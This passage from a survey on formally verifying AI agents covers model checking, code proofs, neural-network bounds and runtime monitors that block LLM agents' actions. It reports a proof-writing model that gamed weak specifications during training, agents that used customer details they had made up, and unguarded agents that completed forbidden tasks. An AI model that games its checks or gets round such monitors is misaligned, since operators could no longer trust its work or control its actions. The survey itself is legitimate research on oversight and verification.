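| The requirements | 2 | The modelled pilot chose a landing site one time step too late |

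The researchers, rather than the checker, found one of the five errors in the rules while rewriting a requirement for nuXmv. The rules let the copilot recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable, but the requirement included that check.

The translation errors are more worrying, because they can make a faulty agent appear correct. A wrong type for the air-brake variable made nuXmv "prove" every property that should have failed. The researchers suspected type errors when nuXmv proved some properties immediately. A simple precaution is to include a few properties known to be false. If the checker proves one of them, the model is wrong.

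Verifying the copilot also required a realistic environment model. Without one, nuXmv returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot had diagnosed it. The researchers therefore added facts about the aircraft from a flight simulator, such as the relation between throttle and altitude. Excluding the first case is clearly right, but the second seems possible, since a satellite receiver may recover when the aircraft moves away from tall buildings. Excluding it therefore leaves a real situation unchecked.

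### Lane changes to the wrong side

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined software that Zenuity, a Swedish company, was developing. The software manages the stages of a lane change. One of its safety requirements is that the car moves to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had found that the car could signal right, check the traffic on the right and then move left.

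The researchers translated the program by hand into models for two tools, Supremica and TLC. The Supremica model had 76 locations (roughly, points in the program) and 20 variables. Even with only two values per variable, this would allow about 80 million combinations (76 × 2²⁰), but the model combined with the requirement could reach only 1,522,117 states. Supremica checked them in less than a second and returned a counterexample with 43 events. TLC's counterexample had five steps, partly because one step in its model covers several events in Supremica's. Selvaraj (2022) reports in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* that reviews and simulation confirmed the fault was in the software itself.

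Supremica explored 1.5 million states in less than a second, and Agent JPF took nearly two hours to explore 365. These times are a poor way to compare the tools' quality, because Agent JPF ran the aircraft agent's actual code between its stored states, while Supremica explored a simplified model that people had already prepared.

Preparing such models takes time and can introduce errors, and Selvaraj expects that translation by hand will not scale well to larger programs. He also tried two algorithms that learn a model by interacting with the code. One failed, and the other succeeded only after the researchers simplified the program, for instance by merging variables. The simplified model made the lane-change requirement difficult to express.

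Selvaraj also warns about environment models that make the agent's task too easy. In his example, a faulty car never brakes, but the modelled obstacles always move out of its way, so a tool can prove that the car is safe. In the runway example, an agent that ignores late notices would pass if every notice in the model arrived before any flight asked to land. One way to detect this problem is to replace the agent with a deliberately bad one, such as an agent that never changes a plan. If the checker verifies that agent too, the environment model is missing the situations in which it would fail.

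### Agents that act with some probability

If part of an agent works correctly only most of the time, a violation is usually possible, so it is more useful to ask how likely one is. Humphrey and Muñoz mention PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilistic behavior. Its models attach probabilities to the steps between states, and its properties can set limits on probabilities, such as "the probability of scheduling a blocked landing is at most 0.3%".

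Suppose a component misreads 2% of closure notices, and every misreading that goes undetected leads to a blocked landing. A second component catches 90% of the misreadings and sends those notices back for another reading. Let x be the probability that the agent eventually accepts a wrong reading of a notice. Then

x = 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.002/0.982 ≈ 0.20%

The 0.1 stands for misreadings that the second component misses, and the 0.9x stands for those it catches, after which the process starts again. A probabilistic model checker solves a set of such equations, one for each state.

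This calculation assumes that each new reading has the same 2% chance of error, whatever happened before. If the component misreads the same 2% of notices every time, it rereads each of them until the second component misses the error. The agent then accepts a wrong reading of 2% of notices, ten times as many as calculated.

The 2% error rate usually has to be estimated by testing, which leaves it uncertain. Even if the component read 150 notices without an error, its true error rate could still be about 2%. Calculating the exact consequences of that figure with a model checker does not reduce this uncertainty.

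Some events have no known probability, such as the wording an airport chooses for its next notice. The checker can leave their probabilities unspecified and calculate the worst case. If the component misreads 5% of notices with unusual wording, the worst case is that every notice has such wording, and x rises to about 0.52%. A single bad run is no longer a counterexample, because a limit of 0.3% allows some bad runs. To disprove the limit, the checker has to find a set of bad runs whose combined probability is above 0.3%.

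### Why language models are different

A probabilistic model can represent the randomness in how many language-model agents choose their actions, but it would have far too many states to explore. A language model chooses its next action using all the text in its context, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls, so the state has to include all of that text. The number of possible texts is finite because the context has a maximum length. But even if a model had only two plausible words at each of 100 positions, a single message could take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, forms.

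Storing the states already seen no longer helps much, because different runs rarely produce exactly the same text. An agent may write "runway 27 is closed" in one run and "27 is unavailable" in another. Abstracting these to one state is safe only if the model would act the same way after both, and nobody knows how to establish that in general. A rational agent's plan specifies which beliefs it depends on, so the checker can ignore everything else. With a language model, any part of the text might affect the choice, as Brooker's misleading notices showed.

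Engineers can avoid the problem by having the checker assume that the language model might request any available action at each step. The checker then explores only how the surrounding program responds. For the runway agent, that program could check each scheduling request against the known notices and refuse any landing they rule out. A property that holds under this assumption holds for every language model, including one that behaves badly. The method cannot show that flights receive landing times, because the assumption also allows a model that never schedules a landing.

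Testers can also group the text into broad situations, such as "notice read" and "landing scheduled", and use recorded runs to estimate the probability that the agent moves from one to another. This model is small enough to check, but it describes only the average behaviour in those recordings. Two texts in the same group may lead to very different actions, and a new kind of request may change all the probabilities.

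The problem is easier when the agent must write its plan in a restricted language, as in He and colleagues' system, because a tool can check the plan without modelling how the language model produced it.

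## Proofs about program code and neural networks

A model checker has to visit every reachable state, which becomes difficult when a program handles large numbers or lists of any length. *Deductive verification* works from the text of the program instead. An engineer writes down what each piece of code must do, and a tool checks a proof that the code does it for every possible input.

### A five-line function

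A *precondition* is what must be true when a function starts, and a *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. An *invariant* is a statement that stays true while the program runs, for example at the start of every pass through a loop.

The function below should return True if notice n is in force at time t. Times are in whole minutes since a past midnight UTC, so `t % 1440`, the remainder after dividing t by 1,440, is the minute of the day.

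```
def in_force(n, t):
    if t < n.start or t >= n.end: return False
    if t >= n.stop: return False
    m = t % 1440
    return n.daily_from <= m <= n.daily_to
```

For the runway closure, daily_from is 480 (0800) and daily_to is 960 (1600). The precondition is 0 ≤ daily_from < daily_to ≤ 1440. The postcondition repeats the earlier definition of "in force": the function returns True exactly when

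start ≤ t < end ∧ t < stop ∧ daily_from ≤ t mod 1440 < daily_to

The proof takes each way of leaving the function in turn.

- If the function returns at line 2, t is outside the notice's period of validity, so False is correct.
- If it returns at line 3, a cancellation or replacement has taken effect, so False is correct again.
- It reaches line 5 only if start ≤ t < end and t < stop. It remains to show that "daily_from ≤ m ≤ daily_to" and "daily_from ≤ m < daily_to" always agree.

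The two conditions differ when `m` equals `daily_to`, so the checker rejects the function. A solver can supply a case, such as 1600 on 7 December, when the function returns `True` although that day's closure has just ended. If the programmer changes the last `<=` to `<`, the two conditions become identical and the checker accepts the function for every notice and every minute.

Tests could easily miss this error. A test at 1600 on 18 December would miss it because the whole notice expires then and line 2 returns False. A test of a closure that lasts until midnight would also miss it, because m never reaches 1,440. A proof could miss it too if the postcondition were weaker, because the faulty function never reports a closed runway as open. An agent using it would still obey the rule against landing during a closure. The agent would only refuse some lawful landings at 1600, and the proof exposes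 that because the postcondition includes "exactly when".

The agent also has to check every notice it knows about, which takes a loop:

```
blocked = False
for n in notices:
    if blocks(n, f, r, t): blocked = True
```

The invariant is that `blocked` is True exactly when at least one of the notices examined so far blocks the landing. This holds before the first pass, when the loop has examined no notices and `blocked` is False, and each pass preserves it. The loop ends because the number of unexamined notices falls with each pass. By then it has examined every notice, so `blocked` is True exactly when at least one of them blocks the landing. This proof holds for any number of notices.

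Finding the right invariant is often the hardest part. Suppose the agent puts approved landings in a queue and confirms them later. "The agent has never confirmed a blocked landing" may be true, but it does not guarantee that the next confirmation is safe, because the queue might contain a blocked landing. The engineer has to prove something stronger, that the queue contains no blocked landings either. An invariant is called *inductive* if, whenever it holds before a step, it also holds after that step. To prove that here, the engineer has to consider what happens when a notice arrives while a landing is waiting in the queue.

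### How AI has changed the cost

This kind of reasoning dates from the 1960s, but people have seldom used it because proofs take so long to write. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that published projects often needed 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the ratio was 8, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took roughly 20 person-years to verify. About 11 of those person-years went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods.

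Language models now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the models' mistakes hardly matter here, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs, produced with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, programs that feed them many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that these test programs would not crash on any input up to a set size. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million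 lines and that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker checks the proof, so nobody has to read all of it, but people still have to read the theorem.

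| Project | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, as first verified | The kernel's C code behaves as its formal specification describes | The compiler, assembly code and hardware |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB | Other uses of the libraries, multithreading, dynamic linking, hardware faults |
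| xv6 | After commands such as "echo hello world", the console can show only the correct output or one of a list of errors | Whether any output appears, and whether one process can leak data to another |

The 20 person-years and the few weeks were therefore spent proving different things. A library can silently return a wrong answer and still satisfy the no-crash property. Claude did prove more in some cases. For instance, OpenNET reports that it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

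The xv6 project is a closer match to seL4. If both researchers worked on it full-time, it took a little over half a person-year. They still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Because the theorem does not require the system to produce any output, they also ran it in an emulator and typed the command to check that it responds.

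*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program in the machine code of ordinary PCs, which avoids having to trust the compiler. In 94.5 hours, Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Opus 4.6 through a 6,000-line proof about one step of a compiler. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related step, though the model had their proof as a template.

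Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, measured success rates on 849 tasks from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. In each task, the model received the code and its specification and had to write the proof. These are the results with a general coding agent:

| Model | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 |
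| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 |

In 460 of the tasks, the original developers had broken the proof into smaller steps, called lemmas, and the models received the statements of those lemmas. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and the cost rose to $52 per task. On the hardest project, which manages clusters of computers, it proved only 41% without the lemmas, at $96 each, and the difficulty was often an inductive invariant. The models are now a year old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

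The models also depended on repeated feedback. Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct proof on the first attempt for only 3% of tasks. Results can be much worse in another setting. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports results for models up to Claude Opus 4.7 on 20 programming tasks. The share of tasks where a model passed the tests was 75 to 95 percentage points higher than the share it could prove.

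Yang and colleagues did not test whether models can write the specifications. A weak specification becomes more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Tan trained a model to write verified programs, rewarding it whenever the checker accepted one. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting specifications that did not require the intended result. For example, if the postcondition of `in_force` required only that t be within the notice's dates whenever the function returns True, a function that always returned False would pass. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its attempts, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

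### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network is also a program, but a short one with many numerical parameters, so it has little structure to annotate. Verification tools instead take an *input region*, usually a range for each input, and an *output condition*, and try to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition.

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output:

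- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

The input region is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the condition is y > 0. The simplest method carries a lower and an upper bound through each layer:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 2.
2. So h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 2.
3. So y lies between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

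This is inconclusive because the range includes negative values. However, y could equal −0.5 only if h₁ were 1 and h₂ were 0, which is impossible because h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 requires x₁ = 0. The bounds do not account for the fact that both units depend on the same inputs.

Splitting the region restores the connection. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Where x₁ < x₂, h₁ is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5. The condition therefore holds everywhere in the region. If the condition were y > 1, the input x₁ = x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 0.5.

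Each hidden unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools split into cases only when necessary, and they get tighter bounds by carrying formulas as well as numbers through the layers.

### Collision avoidance and the present scale

The standard example in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its early design looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers trained 45 small networks to replace. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

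*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. This held for all 42 networks checked.

Such a proof covers a single piece of advice, but an encounter involves many in succession. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters and found collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight, so the real system would face a harder task. The runway agent's scheduling property likewise failed to cover successive decisions when a flight was delayed.

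Engineers can now verify neural networks with commercial software, as MathWorks shows in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 verification competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next round was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

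The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems, which ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. Each set had a total time limit of six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses were right. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool reporting a violation to produce an input that caused it. They then ran the network on that input themselves, because some tools had reported outputs that differed from those of the standard software. Dijkstra's concern about imperfect arithmetic applies here too, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds numbers.

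Although VGG-16 is large, the tools can prove only limited properties of it. A typical verification problem for an image classifier is to determine whether the label can change when each pixel of one picture varies slightly. No set of pixel ranges contains every picture of a clear runway and excludes every picture of a blocked one. Proofs about networks that process camera images therefore cover only slight variations of particular pictures. The inputs to ACAS Xu, by contrast, are physical quantities that an engineer can specify directly.

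Proofs about language models are harder still. The largest models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16, but a faster tool would not be enough to prove that a text is a correct reading of a rule. A model receives text as long lists of numbers, and small changes in those numbers do not correspond to small changes in meaning. Inserting "not" into a notice reverses the rule but changes few of the numbers, while a complete rewording changes nearly all of them and may leave the rule as it was. So no range of numbers describes all the texts that close runway 09/27 except for emergencies.

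The output condition is missing too. It would need a formula that determines which readings of any notice are correct, and anyone who had that formula could use it to translate the notices without the language model. Narrower conditions can be stated, such as that swapping words from a fixed list of synonyms never changes the output, but a model that always misreads the closure hours in the same way would satisfy this condition.

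### Where verified software fails

Proofs have a good record in the code they cover. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found a few bugs in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. They found none in its verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had errors in its optimisation steps.

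In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

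The runway function could fail in the same way. Suppose a notice closes the runway from 2200 to 0600, and the program that reads notices passes these times on unchanged, as 1320 and 360. No minute of the day is both at least 1320 and less than 360, so `in_force` always returns False and the agent treats the runway as open all night. The proof is still valid, because it assumes daily_from is less than daily_to. Eurocontrol's rule that a period must not run past midnight guarantees this only if somebody enforces it. Connecting code is therefore a good place to concentrate tests, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for it that could find 13 of their 16 bugs.

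A recent example is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having Claude try to break the program with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs. The part that opens archive files, which no theorem covered, crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The same kind of file triggered a memory error in the software that runs all programs written in the proof language Lean.

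The theorem about compression does not cover that file, because the program's own compressor did not produce it. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from program code to the effects of AI systems on the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be about a probability. For the runway agent, it might show that the chance of a landing on a closed runway is below one in a million per day, given a model of delays, weather and late notices.

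The proposal is a response to the limits of testing, which are most serious for very rare failures and for AI systems that can detect a test. Engineers calculate safety margins for bridges and aircraft before anyone uses them, and the proposal is to do something similar for AI. AI is also expected to do much of the work of building models and proofs, which people can trust because they can check the result without trusting the AI.

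Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. A strong guarantee would need a detailed model of the relevant physics, biology and human behaviour. It would also require measuring the starting conditions, which nobody can do. For example, no existing model would let anyone prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. The specification is also a problem, because "harm" has no accepted formal definition. Tan's results suggest that a capable system might satisfy a flawed definition in ways its writers never intended.

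Supporters reply that the world model need not be exact. It can include several rival hypotheses or wide ranges of values, as long as the proof holds for all of them. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the two diverge. Specifications can begin with narrow tasks, such as the runway agent's, whose rules do not require a definition of harm.

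These replies are persuasive for engineered systems with well-understood physics. In Webster and colleagues' head-on encounter, a model that allowed for a range of turn rates could have covered the difference between the first verification model and the flight simulation. But each uncertainty added to a model leaves an agent fewer actions it can prove safe, and a model broad enough to cover everything people might do could leave it none. A narrow specification also omits harms outside its subject, such as a diverted flight running short of fuel.

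The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since committed £59 million to developing the approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce has largely come true for software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has therefore moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions, the parts of the proposal that Dickson doubted.

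The xv6 project shows that even an unusually easy world model needs care. The standards body for the RISC-V processor publishes a formal model of the processor's behaviour, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in that model while using it. They could recognise the error because people designed the processor, so there was an intended behaviour to compare the model with. A model of how passengers, pilots and controllers respond to an agent's decisions can only be compared with what people actually do, which may change once the agent is in service.

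## Checking actions while the agent runs

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against formal rules before the action takes effect. *Runtime monitoring* is less ambitious than proving something about all of the agent's possible runs, because it covers only the run that occurs. It therefore needs no model of how the agent chooses actions, and the same monitor can be used with a rational agent or a language-model agent. However, it gives no advance assurance about what the agent will try to do next.

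### A monitor for the runway agent

The monitor stores the notices it has received, the planned landings with their latest expected times, and any conflict the agent still has to resolve. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor computes the state that would result. If that state satisfies the rules, the monitor allows the action and saves the new state. If not, it blocks the action, discards the new state and requests another proposal from the agent.

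Here is a short trace, using the scheduling property and the two-minute limit for resolving conflicts:

| Time | Event | Monitor's state and response |
|---|---|---|
| 0700 | Agent proposes flight A on 27 at 0750 | No notices known. Allow |
| 0705 | Notice closes 09/27 from 0800 to 1600 | Store the notice. Flight A lands before it starts, so there is no conflict |
| 0706 | Agent proposes flight B on 27 at 0900 | The notice blocks this landing. Block, and give the reason |
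| 0707 | Agent proposes flight B on the other runway at 0900 | Allow |
| 0740 | Crew of flight A report a 20-minute delay | Flight A would now land at 0810. Start a deadline of 0742 |
| 0741 | Agent proposes flight A on the other runway at 0810 | The conflict ends. Allow, and clear the deadline |

At 0740 the trace has not yet satisfied or broken the two-minute rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles such cases with four verdicts: satisfied so far, violated so far, permanently satisfied and permanently violated. Its monitor blocks an action only if the action would make a violation permanent. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula to keep only the part still to be satisfied, so the work per event does not grow with the length of the trace.

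### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a safety property if every violation requires an action that the monitor can block. The scheduling property meets this condition, but the two-minute rule does not, because an agent can break it by doing nothing. If flight A's conflict were still there at 0742, the monitor would detect the violation immediately but could only alert a controller, because there would be no action to block.

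Liveness properties are harder to check, since no finite trace refutes them. One example, from He and colleagues, is a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor that can block a write still cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. Xiao and colleagues' monitor reminds the agent of any unfinished duty at the end of the session and records a violation if the session closes with the duty still unfinished.

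Sometimes harm is already unavoidable by the time the monitor first has a reason to act. Suppose the agent sends a flight to this airport with too little fuel to go anywhere else, and none of the rules mentions fuel. If a notice then closes both runways, every remaining choice is bad. Only a rule that applied earlier, such as a minimum fuel reserve, would have let the monitor prevent this. Checking a tool's output has a similar limit, because withholding the output from the agent does not undo what the tool did.

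A monitor also cannot apply a rule if it lacks the necessary facts, for example because a notice was lost or an emergency was never recorded. Some rules depend on what a text means, and checking tool names and arguments cannot show, for example, whether advice to a passenger is misleading.

### Constraints, plans and contracts

Three recent systems monitor language-model agents with formal rules, but they differ in how much help the agent gets in finding a lawful action.

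*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies the rules while the model generates each tool call. One rule allows the agent to open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether some continuation could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

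With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the point where the faulty call began. Commercial providers do not expose the word probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C must prompt again from the start. With the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks when it went back and 36.5% when it prompted again. Going back also used fewer tokens.

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues described earlier, verifies the agent's plan before any tool runs and then monitors each call. The program verifier Dafny checks that the plan gives every tool valid inputs, cannot get stuck and obeys the policy on every path. If a check fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. If no revision passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified version. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan, which often include an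 alternative that the policy allows.

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent uses *contracts*, each of which pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee the agent must keep. In the runway example, the assumption could be that notices arrive within five minutes of publication, and the guarantee could be that the agent never schedules a landing blocked by a notice it has received. If a notice arrives late, the report attributes the failure to the message link instead of the agent. After blocking a call, ContrAgent can also tell the agent what it must do first, such as check the refund policy.

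The table gives results for the first two systems, with the figure for the unguarded agent before each arrow. The airline and retail tasks are the simulated customer-service tasks described earlier, though Agent-C was tested on an older version of them. Toolathlon tasks involve long procedures with files, documents and a terminal.

| System | Model | Tasks | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
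|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Soteria | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 58.0% → 100% | 30.0% → 70.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
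| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tests in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29% of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

Soteria's 100% scores mainly confirm that its blocking works, because it blocks any call that breaks its formulas and the researchers used the same formulas to score the runs. The scores don't show that the formulas match the policy, and the researchers had to correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing the results.

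Conformance rates also depend on which rules are counted. When Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs against policy rules, they found that 97 to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking that rule is much less serious than refunding the wrong person.

The gains in success are more informative, and tests on the airline tasks show which parts of Soteria produced its gains. With Gemini 3 Flash, the lawful success rate was 32% whether or not the plan was verified. Letting the agent build its plan from ready-made procedures, such as one for cancellations, raised the rate to 38%. At that stage the agent completed 62% of tasks but broke a rule in more than a third of those. Adding the monitor removed the violations without reducing completions, so lawful success rose to 62%. The monitor also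 made the largest difference with GPT-5.4-mini, raising success from 50% to 60%.

Enforcement can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On Toolathlon, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks, counting runs with violations, compared with 18.6% under Soteria. Soteria also raised the cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because it makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon it makes only one plan, and the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

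Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service and includes requests the agent must refuse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, they compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
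| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The 32% figure comes from an agent that never saw the rules, so an agent with the rules in its instructions is a fairer comparison. ContrAgent's main advantage over that agent is that it blocks far less legitimate work. Its performance also depends less on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, correct refusals fell to 45% when the rules were only in the instructions, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

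### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. In one design, the agent acted without a check. In the other two, the same language model also served as a verifier that could reject an action and ask for a revision. One of these verifiers had only general instructions, while the other also had the company's policy rules.

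For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions. Yet the share of tasks that agents completed both correctly and without a violation was below 5% in all but one setting:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
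| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Verification also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed, which is the "tax" of the title.

The main cause was that the agents often acted on customer details they had made up rather than obtained from the customer or a tool. Under the verifier with policy rules, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of retail tasks, and nearly all of those runs contained a violation. This is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94% unless the verifier and the later audit counted different violations. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has trouble establishing where an identifier came from. They recommend checking in code that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result.

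Agents seldom recovered after a block. The paper's summary gives GPT-OSS-20B a recovery rate of 21% on airline tasks and near zero on retail. The two figures seem to use different measures, and the retail figure for this model is based on only three rejections. On the measure with more cases, agents checked by the verifier with policy rules went on to complete 17 to 24% of tasks in three of the four settings and 6% in the fourth (GLM-4-9B on retail).

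Lawful success was just as rare without a verifier, so these results do not show that checking actions made the agents fail. Soteria's newer results show that agents can succeed under enforcement. Four models completed 60 to 88% of airline tasks and 35 to 90% of retail tasks without violating its formulas. Much of the gap between the two studies existed before any enforcement, since the unguarded models in He and colleagues' tests completed 28 to 52% of airline tasks lawfully, while Sah and colleagues' completed less than 1%. He and colleagues tested stronger models, and the two teams judged violations by different rules.

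Soteria's design probably helps as well. Its formulas can require a value to come from a particular earlier call, for instance a refund amount from the reservation record, and its plan gives a blocked agent a next step to take. Nobody has separated these effects by running Soteria with the two models that Sah and colleagues used.

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding among the 38 studies in their systematic review, but add that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They assessed the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme for rating the certainty of evidence. Two claims were rated "Moderate". The other seven got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

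According to the review, runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. One of the review's headline results, a 65% reduction in unsafe actions, comes from a single study of household agents. The main search ended in May 2026, before Soteria and ContrAgent appeared, and only one reviewer did the original screening. A repeat search in September found ten eligible papers that the first search should have caught.

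### Alarms on harmless runs

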